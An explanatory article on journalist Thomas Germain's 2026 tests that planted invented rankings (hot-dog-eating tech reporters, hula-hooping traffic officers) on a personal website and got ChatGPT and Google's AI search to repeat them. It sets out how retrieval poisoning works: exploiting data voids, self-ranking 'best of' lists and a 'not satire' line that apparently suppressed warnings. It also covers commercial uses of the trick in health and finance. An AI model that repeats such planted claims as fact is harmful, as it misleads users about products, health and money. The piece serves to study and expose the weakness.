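# Thomas Germain's tests of whether AI chatbots and AI search repeat planted claims

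## How AI search tools turn web pages into answers

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a senior technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim as fact. He also reported that companies were using the same trick to promote what they sell.

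Germain tested AI search tools, which search the web and write an answer from what they find, whereas older search engines return a list of pages. *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, sorts these tools into chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and summaries that appear on an ordinary results page. Google's AI Overviews are summaries of this kind, shown at or near the top of its results. Google also has a chatbot-style version of search, AI Mode, and a separate chatbot app, Gemini.

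### Training data and retrieval

The language model inside each of these products learns from a huge amount of text before its release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists that model's training data, which included public web documents, pages collected by crawlers (programs that copy web pages), licensed data, data from users of Google's services and AI-generated data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar, shorter list for GPT-5.2, a model behind ChatGPT.

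Training turns text into numerical settings called the model's weights. That text has an end date, the knowledge cutoff, so a model working from its weights alone could not report last night's football score. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with a cutoff of January 2025. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, lists its cutoff as 31 August 2025.

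Retrieval fills that gap. When a user asks a question, software fetches web pages and adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, and its weights don't change. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

The AI tools retrieved Germain's page from the web, though some commentary described the case as poisoning of training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reposted an extract from Germain's article and began by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data. The dates don't fit that explanation. Google's *Just ask anything* announced Gemini 3 as the new default model for AI Overviews worldwide, a change that PPC Land's *Google's AI Overviews upgrade Gemini 3 powers smoother chat handoffs* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026. If the version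 in AI Overviews shares Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff, its training text ended about a year before Germain wrote his page. It is unclear which ChatGPT model answered him, but GPT-5.2's cutoff was also more than five months before his test.

Some early answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to give it more weight. This is a second clue that they were using the live page, because editing a page can't change a model that has already been trained. Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, gave the better explanation in the comments. He had run a similar test and concluded that retrieved text outweighed what the model had learned in training.

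A lie that an AI tool retrieves from a web page lasts only as long as the tool keeps finding and choosing that page, so the company can change the answer by dropping the page. A lie in the training data could persist until the company retrains or replaces the model. Crawlers collect public pages for later models, so Germain's page may yet end up in training data and Schneier's worry has some basis, but Germain's test isn't evidence for it.

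### From the question to the answer

Google (2026) released a guide for website owners in May that explains how retrieval works in its own products. The tool first turns one question into several searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said in a podcast that the system gets results for each search and then combines them into one answer.

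Each search runs against Google's index, its stored record of the web, and the ranking systems of ordinary search put the matching pages in order. To be included, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the line or two of text under a link. It needs no special code. Google also says that its models look for more supporting pages while generating an answer. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining AI Overviews* that this is why an overview can link to pages outside the usual ten results. The model uses the relevant passages to write a single answer, and the system attaches links to pages that are supposed to support it.

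For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Of the websites the overviews cited, 29.8 percent did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so a page can be used in Google's AI answer without ranking on the first page.

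In Google's favour, the cited sites scored as more credible on average than the sites on the first page of results. But this finding is based on trending searches, which usually have plenty of web pages about them, and it may not hold for questions that hardly anyone asks.

Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4.1 percent conflicted with the source, and another 7.0 percent had no basis in the text that the team could recover. A planted claim would pass this check if the overview copied it accurately, because the check compares claims only with the cited pages. Google has argued since 2024 that retrieval makes AI Overviews less likely to hallucinate, or invent facts. That may well be true, but retrieval does not stop an overview from repeating a false claim that is already on the page.

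### When only one page matches

Since Google's beginnings, its ordinary search has guarded against bad pages partly by treating a link from one site to another as a sign that somebody found the page useful. Meghna Chakrabarti, who hosted On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio discussion with Germain in May 2026, summed this up as the idea that the more links lead to a page, the more useful it must be. Links are harder to fake than words because they sit on other people's websites. Google's ranking also uses many other signals.

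This defence works by comparing pages that match the same search. A search for "best accounting software" matches many pages, including reviews in established publications that other sites have linked to for years, so an unknown seller's new page, which has no links to it, starts far down the results. But when only one page on the web really answers a search, that page comes first even without links, because it has no competitors.

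This situation is called a data void, a search subject on which the web holds little or no reliable material. In May 2025, nine months before Germain's test, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* acknowledged that voids can let lower-quality information through and said Google had rolled out improvements to stop overviews from appearing on such searches. Germain's subject was an extreme case. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* described the Google Search trend data for it as a flat line. His website, which he told On Point is basically a business card, brought no authority of its own either.

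Even a popular subject can have a void, because few pages match a search with enough qualifiers. Query fan-out could make this worse, since the tool may issue narrow searches that the user never typed, and one of them may land in a void. It could also help by finding independent pages that the original wording would have missed. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the question.

### A seller at the top of its own list

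People have tried to push pages up search rankings for as long as those rankings have existed. This is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and much of it is harmless, such as writing clear headings and making pages load quickly. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is a newer offshoot that aims to get a brand or page into AI answers.

In its guide, Google tells website owners that they don't need GEO tactics such as creating special files for AI systems, splitting pages into small pieces or rewriting them for machines. It also warns that seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites helps less than people think. Google's reason is that its AI features rely on the same ranking systems as ordinary search, so ordinary SEO still applies. This also means that when few pages compete on a topic, anyone who can get a page to the top of the results can supply the material for the AI's answer.

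One way to plant a claim is to publish a self-ranking list, a "best of" article that puts the publisher's own product first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study in which ChatGPT cited such lists in something like 44 percent of cases where a user wanted the best of something. He mentioned the figure in passing and did not name the study.

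In an invented example of the technique, a small company sells a bookkeeping program called Hoofledger. It publishes an article on its blog, "The seven best accounting programs for travelling farriers", which ranks Hoofledger first and gives each of six better-known rivals a lukewarm sentence or two. No other page on the web compares accounting software for people who shoe horses. A farrier then asks an AI search tool which program to buy.

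The tool could stop right there. If its systems recognise that almost nothing reliable matches the question, they can withhold the AI answer and show plain links. Suppose they don't. The question becomes a handful of searches, perhaps for farrier accounting software, for mileage tracking and for invoicing apps, and the Hoofledger article comes back at the top of at least one of them. Here the ranking system could mark the page down because its publisher and its winner are the same company. It could also look for a second, independent publisher that agrees. (This check has a weakness: if three other blogs have copied the list, a crude count of sources would find four in agreement.)

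The model has another chance to catch the problem when it writes the answer. The conflict of interest is not hard to spot, because the name of the site matches the name of the top product in the article. A careful answer might read: "According to the company that sells it, Hoofledger is the best choice for travelling farriers." A careless one would leave out the attribution. A claim-by-claim comparison with the page would find no error in that version, but it would present a company's claim about its own product as a verdict on the market that nobody independent has reached.

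In an ordinary list of results, the farrier would have seen the seller's web address next to the headline and discounted the ranking. Germain made the same point about his own page in the Scientific American interview, saying that a visitor who finds a man's website calling him the world's greatest can work out that he may be biased. *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey* (2026), a post on a British government design blog, describes a similar loss of context for people looking for public services. According to the post, AI assistants extract the answer that seems most relevant and strip away the detail around it, and the usual danger is that the answer leaves out something important rather than that it is false.

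Users have to check an AI answer themselves by following its links. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced changes to how Google's AI answers display links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that more links would appear near the text they support, but gave no rollout dates for most of the changes. Three weeks later, Chakrabarti tried AI Mode on air with a question about the Supreme Court. Under one set of arguments she found a single tiny icon, which led to an Instagram page, although a fuller list of sources ran down the side of the screen.

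### Glue, rocks and planted pages

AI Overviews had repeated nonsense before anyone tried to make them. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing absurd answers. One suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Another, which a reporter confirmed for Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*, recommended eating one to three rocks a day.

Google explained both answers in its post *AI Overviews* at the end of that month. The glue answer came from a discussion forum, where people post sarcasm and jokes alongside real advice. The rocks answer came from an Onion satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and very few pages addressed the question seriously, a shortage known as a data void. The system therefore linked to one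 of the few sites that covered it. Retrieval worked much the same way for Germain's page two years later.

Nobody wrote the rock article to fool a search tool; it happened to match an odd question. Someone who plants a claim can instead choose a question that the web does not answer and write a page to fit it. That makes the failure repeatable and harder to filter. Google said in 2024 that it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on forum posts in answers that might mislead. A serious comparison of accounting programs on a company blog has none of the features those filters target.

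## The hot dog and traffic officer tests, February 2026

The idea for the test came from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation at the marketing agency Amsive. She told Germain that anyone could change the answers in AI Overviews and ChatGPT by publishing one article anywhere online. He told On Point that he found it hard to believe Google Search was so easy to trick, so he tried it.

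Germain wanted the false claim to be about himself and to be stupid, because a stupid claim would draw attention to a problem he took seriously. He could have called himself the best technology reporter, but he told Scientific American that this was maybe not ethical. Hot dogs struck him as funny, and nobody was likely to lose money or harm their health by believing him.

### The page and its warning signs

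Germain wrote in his BBC article about the test, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, that the work took him 20 minutes. He posted the result on his website, which had few visitors, under the title "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". In it, he claimed that competitive hot dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at an invented 2026 championship in South Dakota. He listed himself as the winner, with seven and a half hot dogs.

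The rest of the list mixed reporters Germain had made up with real ones who had let him use their names. One of Schneier's readers posted an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that ranked Drew Harwell of the Washington Post second and Nicky Woolf, from Germain's podcast, third. The real names made the page slightly harder to dismiss, because a reader or a program that looked them up would have found working journalists.

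Other details should have raised doubts. The page cited no organiser, local newspaper, published results or other outside source for the contest. It called the event the "South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship" in one place and the "South Dakota Hot Dog International" in another. Germain's page was online by 5 February, so a 2026 international championship would have had to take place in the first five weeks of the year without anyone else writing about it.

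A reporter could believably eat seven and a half hot dogs, but that planted total looks like a joke as the winning score at an international championship. At the real contest that the hot dog company Nathan's holds every July, Joey Chestnut won in 2026 with 66 hot dogs in ten minutes and Miki Sudo won the women's title with 38.75, according to FOX6's *Nathan's hot dog eating contest champs Chestnut, Sudo win again in 2026* (2026).

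None of these signs proves much alone, since honest bloggers often leave out their sources and people often get the names of events wrong. But anyone who noticed two or three would have wanted a second source, and there wasn't one. Attributing the claim to Germain's own website would have been enough, even if an AI search tool could not tell that the contest was fictional.

Gemini did nearly the opposite. In one answer it presented the winner's blog post as reporting, introducing the ranking with the bolded words "According to the reporting on" the championship.

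### Results by product

Within that first day, both Google products Germain tried, the Gemini app and AI Overviews, repeated his text. Gizmodo described the copying as almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not.

Most coverage treated Claude's result as good judgement. In *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, Landymore credited Claude with not being duped, and Germain wrote that it "wasn't fooled". Gizmodo, however, allowed that Claude might only have been slower to pick up the page.

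If Claude retrieved the page and rejected its claim, something in the product worked as a defence. If Claude didn't search the web for that question, or searched an index that did not yet contain the page, which was less than a day old, it never encountered the claim and might have repeated it if asked a week later. The text of Claude's replies could settle this. A reply that mentioned the South Dakota contest and called it doubtful would show that Claude had found the page, while a reply that showed no knowledge of the ranking could mean that Claude had missed the page or had found it and discarded it without saying so. Germain's verdict alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence that Claude is harder to trick than its rivals.

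Germain recalled on On Point that the tools that repeated the claim sometimes warned that it might be a joke, depending on when or how he asked. On 5 February he added the line denying satire, which seemed to make the warnings fade for a while.

If the edit caused that change, the result is more worrying than the original one. The early answers show that the systems could recognize signs of a joke. The new line added no evidence that the contest took place, only the author's word that he was being honest. To a human reader, saying that a hot dog ranking is not satire probably makes it look more like satire. If a system gives weight to such a line, the person planting the claim can use it to remove the warning that the claim may be a joke.

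But AI answers vary from one attempt to the next even when the page stays the same, and Germain did not say how many answers carried the warning before and after the edit. If he asked only a few times, chance could explain the difference. A better test would be to publish matching pages about two equally obscure subjects, include the denial on only one page, and ask about each subject many times.

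### The traffic officers

Germain then published a second list, of the traffic officers who were best at hula-hooping. He made up all the officers, assigned each to a police department and added details about why they were famous. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item from 24 February, reported that the second list worked much as the first had.

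The best evidence for the second test is a search by Kendra Pierre-Louis, who typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google while interviewing Germain for Scientific American. In the AI Overview, which drew on his website, she read that several officers had gained attention for working hula hoops into their routines. It named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly could manage traffic with three hoops spinning.

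In a discussion of the BBC article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* on the forum Tildes, a reader said they had similarly found Germain's page by asking Google's AI about the best hula-hooping officer. These two searches matter because strangers ran them. Germain ran the first test himself, so Google might have tailored its answers to him.

The second list also lacked one of the first list's warning signs. Germain wrote the hot dog page and named himself the winner, so a filter for self-promotion might have caught it. He does not appear to gain anything from Sergeant Chen's fame, so the same filter would have missed the traffic officer list. Only a search for independent evidence of the officers, such as a local news story or a police department's own page, would have exposed it.

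The two tests were otherwise nearly identical. Both used a ranked list by the same author, on the same website, about a subject nobody else had covered. Because the second test also succeeded, the first result was probably not a fluke caused by one odd question. The tests provide little evidence of how the method would work on a different kind of site or a subject with more coverage.

### Corrections and rechecks

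The BBC published Germain's account on 18 February, according to Science Quickly's *A tech journalist, some hot dogs and an AI hoax*, the episode notes for his Scientific American interview. After that, the web had pages explaining the hoax as well as the hoax itself, and the AI answers began to change.

Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs. The AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for competitive eating. When Gizmodo pressed further, Google's answer mentioned a "misinformation case" and a "recent study" of how fabricated blog posts could trick AI systems. It did not name Germain or link to his page or his BBC article. (The "study" was presumably his article, so even the correction got its source slightly wrong.)

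Because no data existed, ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, with the technology journalist Kara Swisher in first place. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT brought up Germain's title and dismissed it, linking to his blog post and to later coverage.

The Donut, however, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews late on 23 February, after several outlets had explained it. This report has no exact date for Gizmodo's article, but the Grok answer posted under Schneier's piece on 25 February already listed Gizmodo among the outlets that had covered the story. The two checks therefore had opposite results within about a week of each other.

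Both could be right. The Donut did not say exactly what it asked, and a small change in wording can lead the tool to different pages. Google may also have corrected the answer between the two checks, or the answer may have varied between users. Germain told On Point that Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company, which was before his article came out, but he also said that the false answer lasted for weeks. If The Donut's check was accurate, the claim survived in some form for at least 18 days after the edit of 5 February, which supports his statement that it lasted for weeks. Google probably did not fix it at a single moment.

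The date of the traffic officer search is also uncertain. Pierre-Louis and Germain discussed a reaction to his BBC article, so they recorded the interview after 18 February, and a copy of the transcript, *The BBC journalist who hacked AI with a hilarious hot dog hoax*, was online by 13 March. If Gizmodo ran its check before the interview, Google had corrected its hot dog answer while its AI Overview still repeated the traffic officer list, which Germain had made in the same way and posted on the same website. The available dates make this order plausible but don't prove it. If Gizmodo ran its check after the interview, Google might have dealt with both pages soon after the recording.

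The first order would make sense given how retrieval works. News coverage concentrated on the hot dogs, so a search on that subject now returned several pages calling the claim false. The hula-hooping officers got a passing mention at most. The new articles alone could have improved the hot dog answer, so Google may not have changed its systems. Grok's answer of 25 February fits this explanation. It called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, described his article as deliberately fake and listed the press coverage.

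By 27 May, Google had stopped repeating the hot dog claim. Live on On Point, Chakrabarti asked it who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist in the world was. Google replied that the question had no real answer because the concept was "a deliberate internet hoax", and it cited Germain. He said he had helped Google with this particular problem by writing about it and telling the company. Chakrabarti did not try the traffic officer question, so her search showed that Google's tool could correctly answer a famous trick question three months later, but showed little about how it would handle a new one.

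### Katie Notopoulos's failed challenge

At least one person tried to take the title from Germain. Katie Notopoulos, a technology reporter at Business Insider, read the BBC article and published her own article ranking herself first. Germain thought she had invented a later contest in Paris. But he remembered that either Google or ChatGPT, he wasn't sure which, still named him the reigning champion.

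Germain suggested several possible reasons, mainly that Notopoulos had to compete with the coverage of his own claim. His claim had appeared on his website, then in the BBC article and then in a few blog posts. The BBC article said the claim was false, but it still connected his name with the subject on one of the best-known news sites in the world.

This is plausible, and if it is right, debunking a planted claim can help that claim hold its position against rivals. But it is possible that her page had not reached the search index when someone asked, or that the wording of the question favoured his. It is also unclear what "reigning champion" meant in that answer. Grok used almost the same phrase about Germain, then explained that he had made it all up. If the answer Notopoulos got was like Grok's, the tool was right to favour an accurate account of the hoax over her page.

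One participant in the Tildes discussion objected that Germain had filled an information vacuum of his own making, and asked how much disinformation it would take to change an existing answer. Germain did not test this. Notopoulos's attempt came closer, and it failed, as one would expect if established answers are harder to change. But it was a single attempt, and the answer she tried to change was itself invented.

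### What the design can support

Germain ran the tests as journalism and never presented them as a controlled experiment. He had no control page and did not publish how many times he asked each tool or how often it gave the false answer.

The missing control matters less than it might seem, because the content of the answers shows what caused them. Nobody else had written about a South Dakota hot dog championship for technology reporters, so an answer that mentioned it in the first days had to come, directly or indirectly, from Germain's page. The same reasoning applies to answers about Sergeant Chen. One clear answer of this kind is enough to prove that an ordinary person with a little-visited website could get a false statement into the products of two of the largest AI companies within a day. It also disproves any claim that their safeguards reliably prevented this at the time.

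A control would have helped explain why the page succeeded. The reason might have been the list format, the close match between the title and the question, the age of the website or its owner's reputation as a journalist. Germain did not vary these factors one at a time. The match with the title is particularly suspect because he knew what he had written and asked about it in nearly the same words. A user who asked more generally which reporters enter eating contests might have got a different answer.

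The missing count is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how often the trick works. Germain reported two planted pages and two successes. A method that worked one time in four would succeed twice in a row about one time in sixteen, so two out of two is compatible with a fairly unreliable trick. Failures are also less likely to become news. Another participant in the Tildes discussion had tried something similar more than a year earlier, asking a chatbot to read pages on a private web server, and found no sign in the server's logs that it had visited. Others pointed out that the chatbot might have used a stored copy or might not have had web search switched on. That result doesn't contradict Germain's, but without a count there is no way to tell which was more typical.

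He also did not measure how long a planted claim lasts if nobody exposes it. He contacted the companies and then told the BBC's audience, so every later recheck partly tested how the tools handled a famous hoax. To measure persistence, he would have had to keep a page unpublicized and continue asking the tools about it in private.

According to Germain, Google objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist is, and OpenAI made a similar point. They were right that the question is rare, but Ray replied in the BBC article that Google itself says 15 percent of the searches it sees each day are completely new. That is a good answer to the suggestion that rare questions don't matter, though a new search may still have a reliable answer on the web, because many people phrase an ordinary question in a way that nobody has used before.

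The tests also don't show that anyone came to harm. On 23 February, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, logged the hot dog test under the title *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*. The entry's AI-generated explanation described the harm as "realized" because the systems had already repeated false claims. That overstates the evidence, since the people known to have seen the false answers were Germain and others checking his story, who all knew it was a hoax or soon found out.

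The unknown success rate may not matter much to someone with something to sell. Germain's page took 20 minutes to write and needed no technical skill. A company can publish a hundred such pages, each aimed at a different narrow question, and profit even if most never appear in an AI answer.

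## Commercial manipulation and why Germain says readers are exposed

Germain's underlying concern was companies planting claims for money. In February, the makers of *The Interface*, the podcast he hosts, raised the possibility that others were steering AI towards untrue information about "health, politics or unregulated products". By May he was telling On Point that bad actors were using the tactic on a "massive scale" and affecting what billions of people see every day. A test with a made-up hot-dog-eating contest can't support a claim that large. He backed it with a few commercial examples and some figures about how people use search.

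### Gummies, hair transplants and gold

The first example in Germain's BBC article was a brand of cannabis gummies. Gizmodo reported that the brand got AI to call its products "free from side effects", which is false. The AI's answer drew on the company's own text. Someone who believed the claim might eat the gummies before driving, or take them with a medicine that interacts with cannabis.

Germain told On Point about a supplement company that made AI dismiss serious health concerns and call its product completely safe. He told Scientific American about reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study a company had put online. He didn't name the product in either interview, so these could be the gummies again or separate cases. Readers who opened a link to marketing copy would probably recognise it, but they could mistake a fake study for independent evidence.

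The second example was a search for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey. According to Gizmodo, the answer came straight from press releases promoting the clinics it ranked highly. A patient who chose a surgeon this way could have a botched operation far from home. Germain said on On Point that a clinic had obviously manipulated the results, but he was partly guessing at the motive. Clinics sent out press releases long before AI search existed, and one written for newspapers could end up in an AI Overview without anyone planning it.

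The third was a search for the best "gold IRA" companies, which sell gold for individual retirement accounts, a type of tax-favoured US savings account. Gizmodo traced this answer to press releases too. Germain told Scientific American that some financial answers drew on sponsored articles, which companies pay publications to run. A saver who trusted such an answer could pay heavy fees or lose money to a scam.

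Press releases and sponsored articles on news sites are harder to spot than a company blog post that ranks the company's own product first, because the news site's name doesn't match the name of the top-ranked product.

Other evidence suggests that seller-supplied text often reaches AI Overviews. For *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*, the product-review site HouseFresh checked the sources behind overviews about air purifiers and classed 38.6 percent of them as product listings or publicity material, such as press releases and sponsored reviews. HouseFresh competes with those pages for readers. The figure also measures dependence on sellers more than deception, because a product listing can be accurate.

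In these cases, promotional text, some of it false, reached AI answers about health and money. Neither Germain nor Gizmodo identified anyone who fell ill, chose a bad clinic or lost money because of one of these answers. Few people would remember months later which search had sent them to a clinic, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. None of the three examples involved politics.

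### Where the 44 percent came from

Three examples also can't establish a massive scale. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cites a self-ranking list for 44 percent of "best of" questions, and this was his main number.

The number almost certainly comes from *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), which the SEO software company Ahrefs published that December. Allsopp gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, consumer products or marketing and design agencies. "Best X" blog lists made up 43.8 percent of the 26,283 web addresses that ChatGPT used as sources.

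Germain's paraphrase is wrong in two ways. Allsopp's figure is a share of links, but Germain reported it as a share of answers. The figure also covers "best of" lists by anyone, including independent reviewers who have no competing product.

Allsopp made a separate count that comes closer to what Germain described. ChatGPT recommended a company and cited that company's own list in 34 percent of the software prompts, 17.2 percent of the agency prompts and 4 percent of the product prompts. His percentages are consistent with 250 prompts in each category, which would make the overall rate about 18 percent, less than half of Germain's figure. The count of self-ranking lists is still inexact, because it includes a few whose publishers did not rank themselves first (DoorLoop, a maker of rental software, ranked itself seventh) and leaves out lists by companies that ChatGPT cited but did not recommend.

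Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, tried to count these lists directly for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. He looked at 232,000 citations that six AI search tools gave in response to prompts about software between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11 percent went to lists in which the publisher promoted its own product. The rate was 10.3 percent for Google's AI Mode and 10.4 percent for the AI search tool Perplexity, but only 3.6 percent for ChatGPT, the product Germain had singled out. If the sample contains only "best of" lists, as it seems to, self-promotional lists would make up an even smaller share of all citations.

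Both companies sell to marketers, who have an interest in hearing that AI answers can be influenced. Allsopp concluded from his data that agencies and software companies should publish such lists. His colleague Makosiewicz (2026) later warned in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* that they can backfire in Google. The practice is common in software, where a recommended company's own list appeared in about one in three ChatGPT answers, but it is much less common than Germain said.

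Allsopp also checked 250 ordinary Google results pages for searches such as "best project management software", and 67.6 percent included a list whose publisher ranked itself first. So people using ordinary search ran into these lists at least as often as people using ChatGPT, which complicates the case against AI. If AI makes the lists more dangerous, the reason must be how people read the answers.

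### Who seems to be speaking

Germain argues that readers can judge a search result by its source, while an AI answer feels like "the company speaking to you". Many of the experts he interviewed thought this made people more likely to be fooled. He said on On Point that people seem to trust AI answers more because a giant technology company appears to be talking with them directly. He also thinks the page design discourages people from using the links by making them small and burying them.

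Pierre-Louis said that even when she opened a link, she often couldn't find the passage the summary had used. Germain agreed and said the information sometimes does not appear on the linked page at all.

In the best recent measurement for AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues checked claims against their cited sources and found that about 11 percent failed, which supports Germain's "sometimes". Some of the supporting text may have been behind paywalls, and the team did not check links to social media. Claims that cited credible websites were not much more likely to match their sources, so a citation to a respected site doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim.

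Other AI tools have done far worse in earlier tests. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50 to 90 percent of statements lacked full support from the cited pages. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the 2025 evaluation measured full support, while Xu and colleagues also accepted claims that a source backed only vaguely.

With a planted claim, though, the link usually does support the sentence. The benefit of opening the link to Germain's page would have been seeing his name at the top of the website.

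### Fewer clicks

People rarely click the sources cited in an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing data that 900 American adults shared with the Pew Research Center in March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

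The Pew data can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because overviews appear more often for certain kinds of question. The team adjusted for the length and form of each search, and the difference remained. But they collected the results pages in April, after the browsing, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who used a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95 percent of that group noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

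In searches where Google would have shown an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search. People with the overview hidden clicked 0.61 times, so the overviews cut these clicks by about 38 percent. With the overview, 72 percent of searches led to no such click, compared with 54 percent without it. The drop came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 percent and reported that links inside the overviews drew about 8 percent of all clicks.

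These results help check two numbers Germain gave in interviews. He told On Point that about 60 percent of searches now begin and end on Google. Combining the experiment's figures for searches with and without overviews also gives a result close to 60 percent. But in the group that never saw an overview, about half of all searches ended without a click to another site, so AI explains only a small part of the 60 percent. He also told Scientific American that Google's traffic to other sites had fallen by as much as 70 percent for certain kinds of searches. He gave no source for this figure. It may be true of some searches, but it is far above the average effect in the experiment.

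Germain treats the missing clicks as a sign that people take AI answers at face value. He may be right, but people can also stop because the question was trivial, because the answer matched what they already knew, or because they thought it was nonsense and asked a friend. More than half of searches also ended without a click when the overviews were hidden, and this does not show that people believed the list of links.

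Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction, but not belief. Their users found search equally good with and without overviews. Clicks fell more among people who said they were comfortable with AI tools. This fits Germain's view, but those people may also just be used to stopping at the overview.

A better clue is an experiment that Xu and colleagues mention, in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. This shows that the summaries can influence readers, but Germain's argument depends on the same words having less influence on an ordinary website, which the experiment doesn't show. Researchers could test this by showing some people a false sentence as an AI answer and others the same sentence under the web address of the company that wrote it, then asking both groups whether it was true. Until someone does this, Germain's claim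 about trust is plausible but mostly unproven.

### Sorting questions by stakes

Germain says AI search can be incredibly useful, and he doesn't tell people to give it up. In the Scientific American interview, he advised people to "do, like, a triage" before relying on an answer, partly by considering how serious a mistake would be. For health, money or anything else that really matters, he said, people should find the page the information came from and check it.

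Germain also considers how many sources exist on a topic. He expects AI to explain Plato's big ideas well because so many sources say the same thing. He would be more careful with product recommendations, which companies are manipulating, and with breaking news or details about a local restaurant. People who want to avoid the problem can use a search engine without AI or add "-AI" to a Google search.

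The advice about stakes is easy to follow because people generally know whether a choice is minor, like picking a sandwich, or serious, like picking a surgeon. During an On Point episode, Germain himself suggested that Chakrabarti ask AI Mode where to have lunch. She got some decent recommendations and would have lost little if they had been bad.

Counting sources is harder. A large number of pages is weak evidence if they all repeat one press release, and an AI answer that merges them into a paragraph makes the repetition difficult to see. This could happen with searches like the ones about gold and hair transplants. To check, a reader would have to open several links and work out who wrote the text on each page, so the AI answer would not save much time.

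Germain wants people to put some "friction", or effort, back into searching, but he called that a tall order because it goes against people's wish for things to be easy. In his On Point appearance, he declined to blame users, because they are busy and the companies have put these answers in front of them. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. Germain thinks that warning isn't enough when the same company designs a page on which the easiest thing is to read the answer and leave.

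### Whether Section 230 protects AI answers

If users won't check AI answers, the companies might have to, and Germain saw a "glimmer of hope" in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. Germain told Scientific American that an AI answer is different because the company is talking to the user directly, so it could be responsible for mistakes in a way it never was before.

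Many lawyers agree with him, but the question is still open in American courts. Section 230 protects companies from liability for material that somebody else provides, and a company can lose that protection by helping to create or develop the material. In March 2026, a federal court in California ruled on this point as it applies to advertising. If other courts follow, platforms may no longer be able to rely on Section 230 for advertising content that their own generative AI tools produce, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The law firm Quinn Emanuel observed that judges in early generative AI cases had been willing to apply ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230.

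Two defamation cases against Google are more closely related to search. In *Defamation by chatbot*, the lawyer Krista Baughman argues that Section 230 does not cover AI output and points to a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which says an AI Overview gave false information about it. The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing, over false accusations that he says came from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Claims Journal (2026) reported that on 24 July a Delaware judge allowed his suit to proceed. She acknowledged that the suit opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but she has not ruled that Google is liable.

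A German regional court held that AI Overviews were Google's own content after they falsely linked two publishing companies to scams, Semafor reported. Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them. The decision doesn't bind American judges, but it rejects the same defence Germain objects to.

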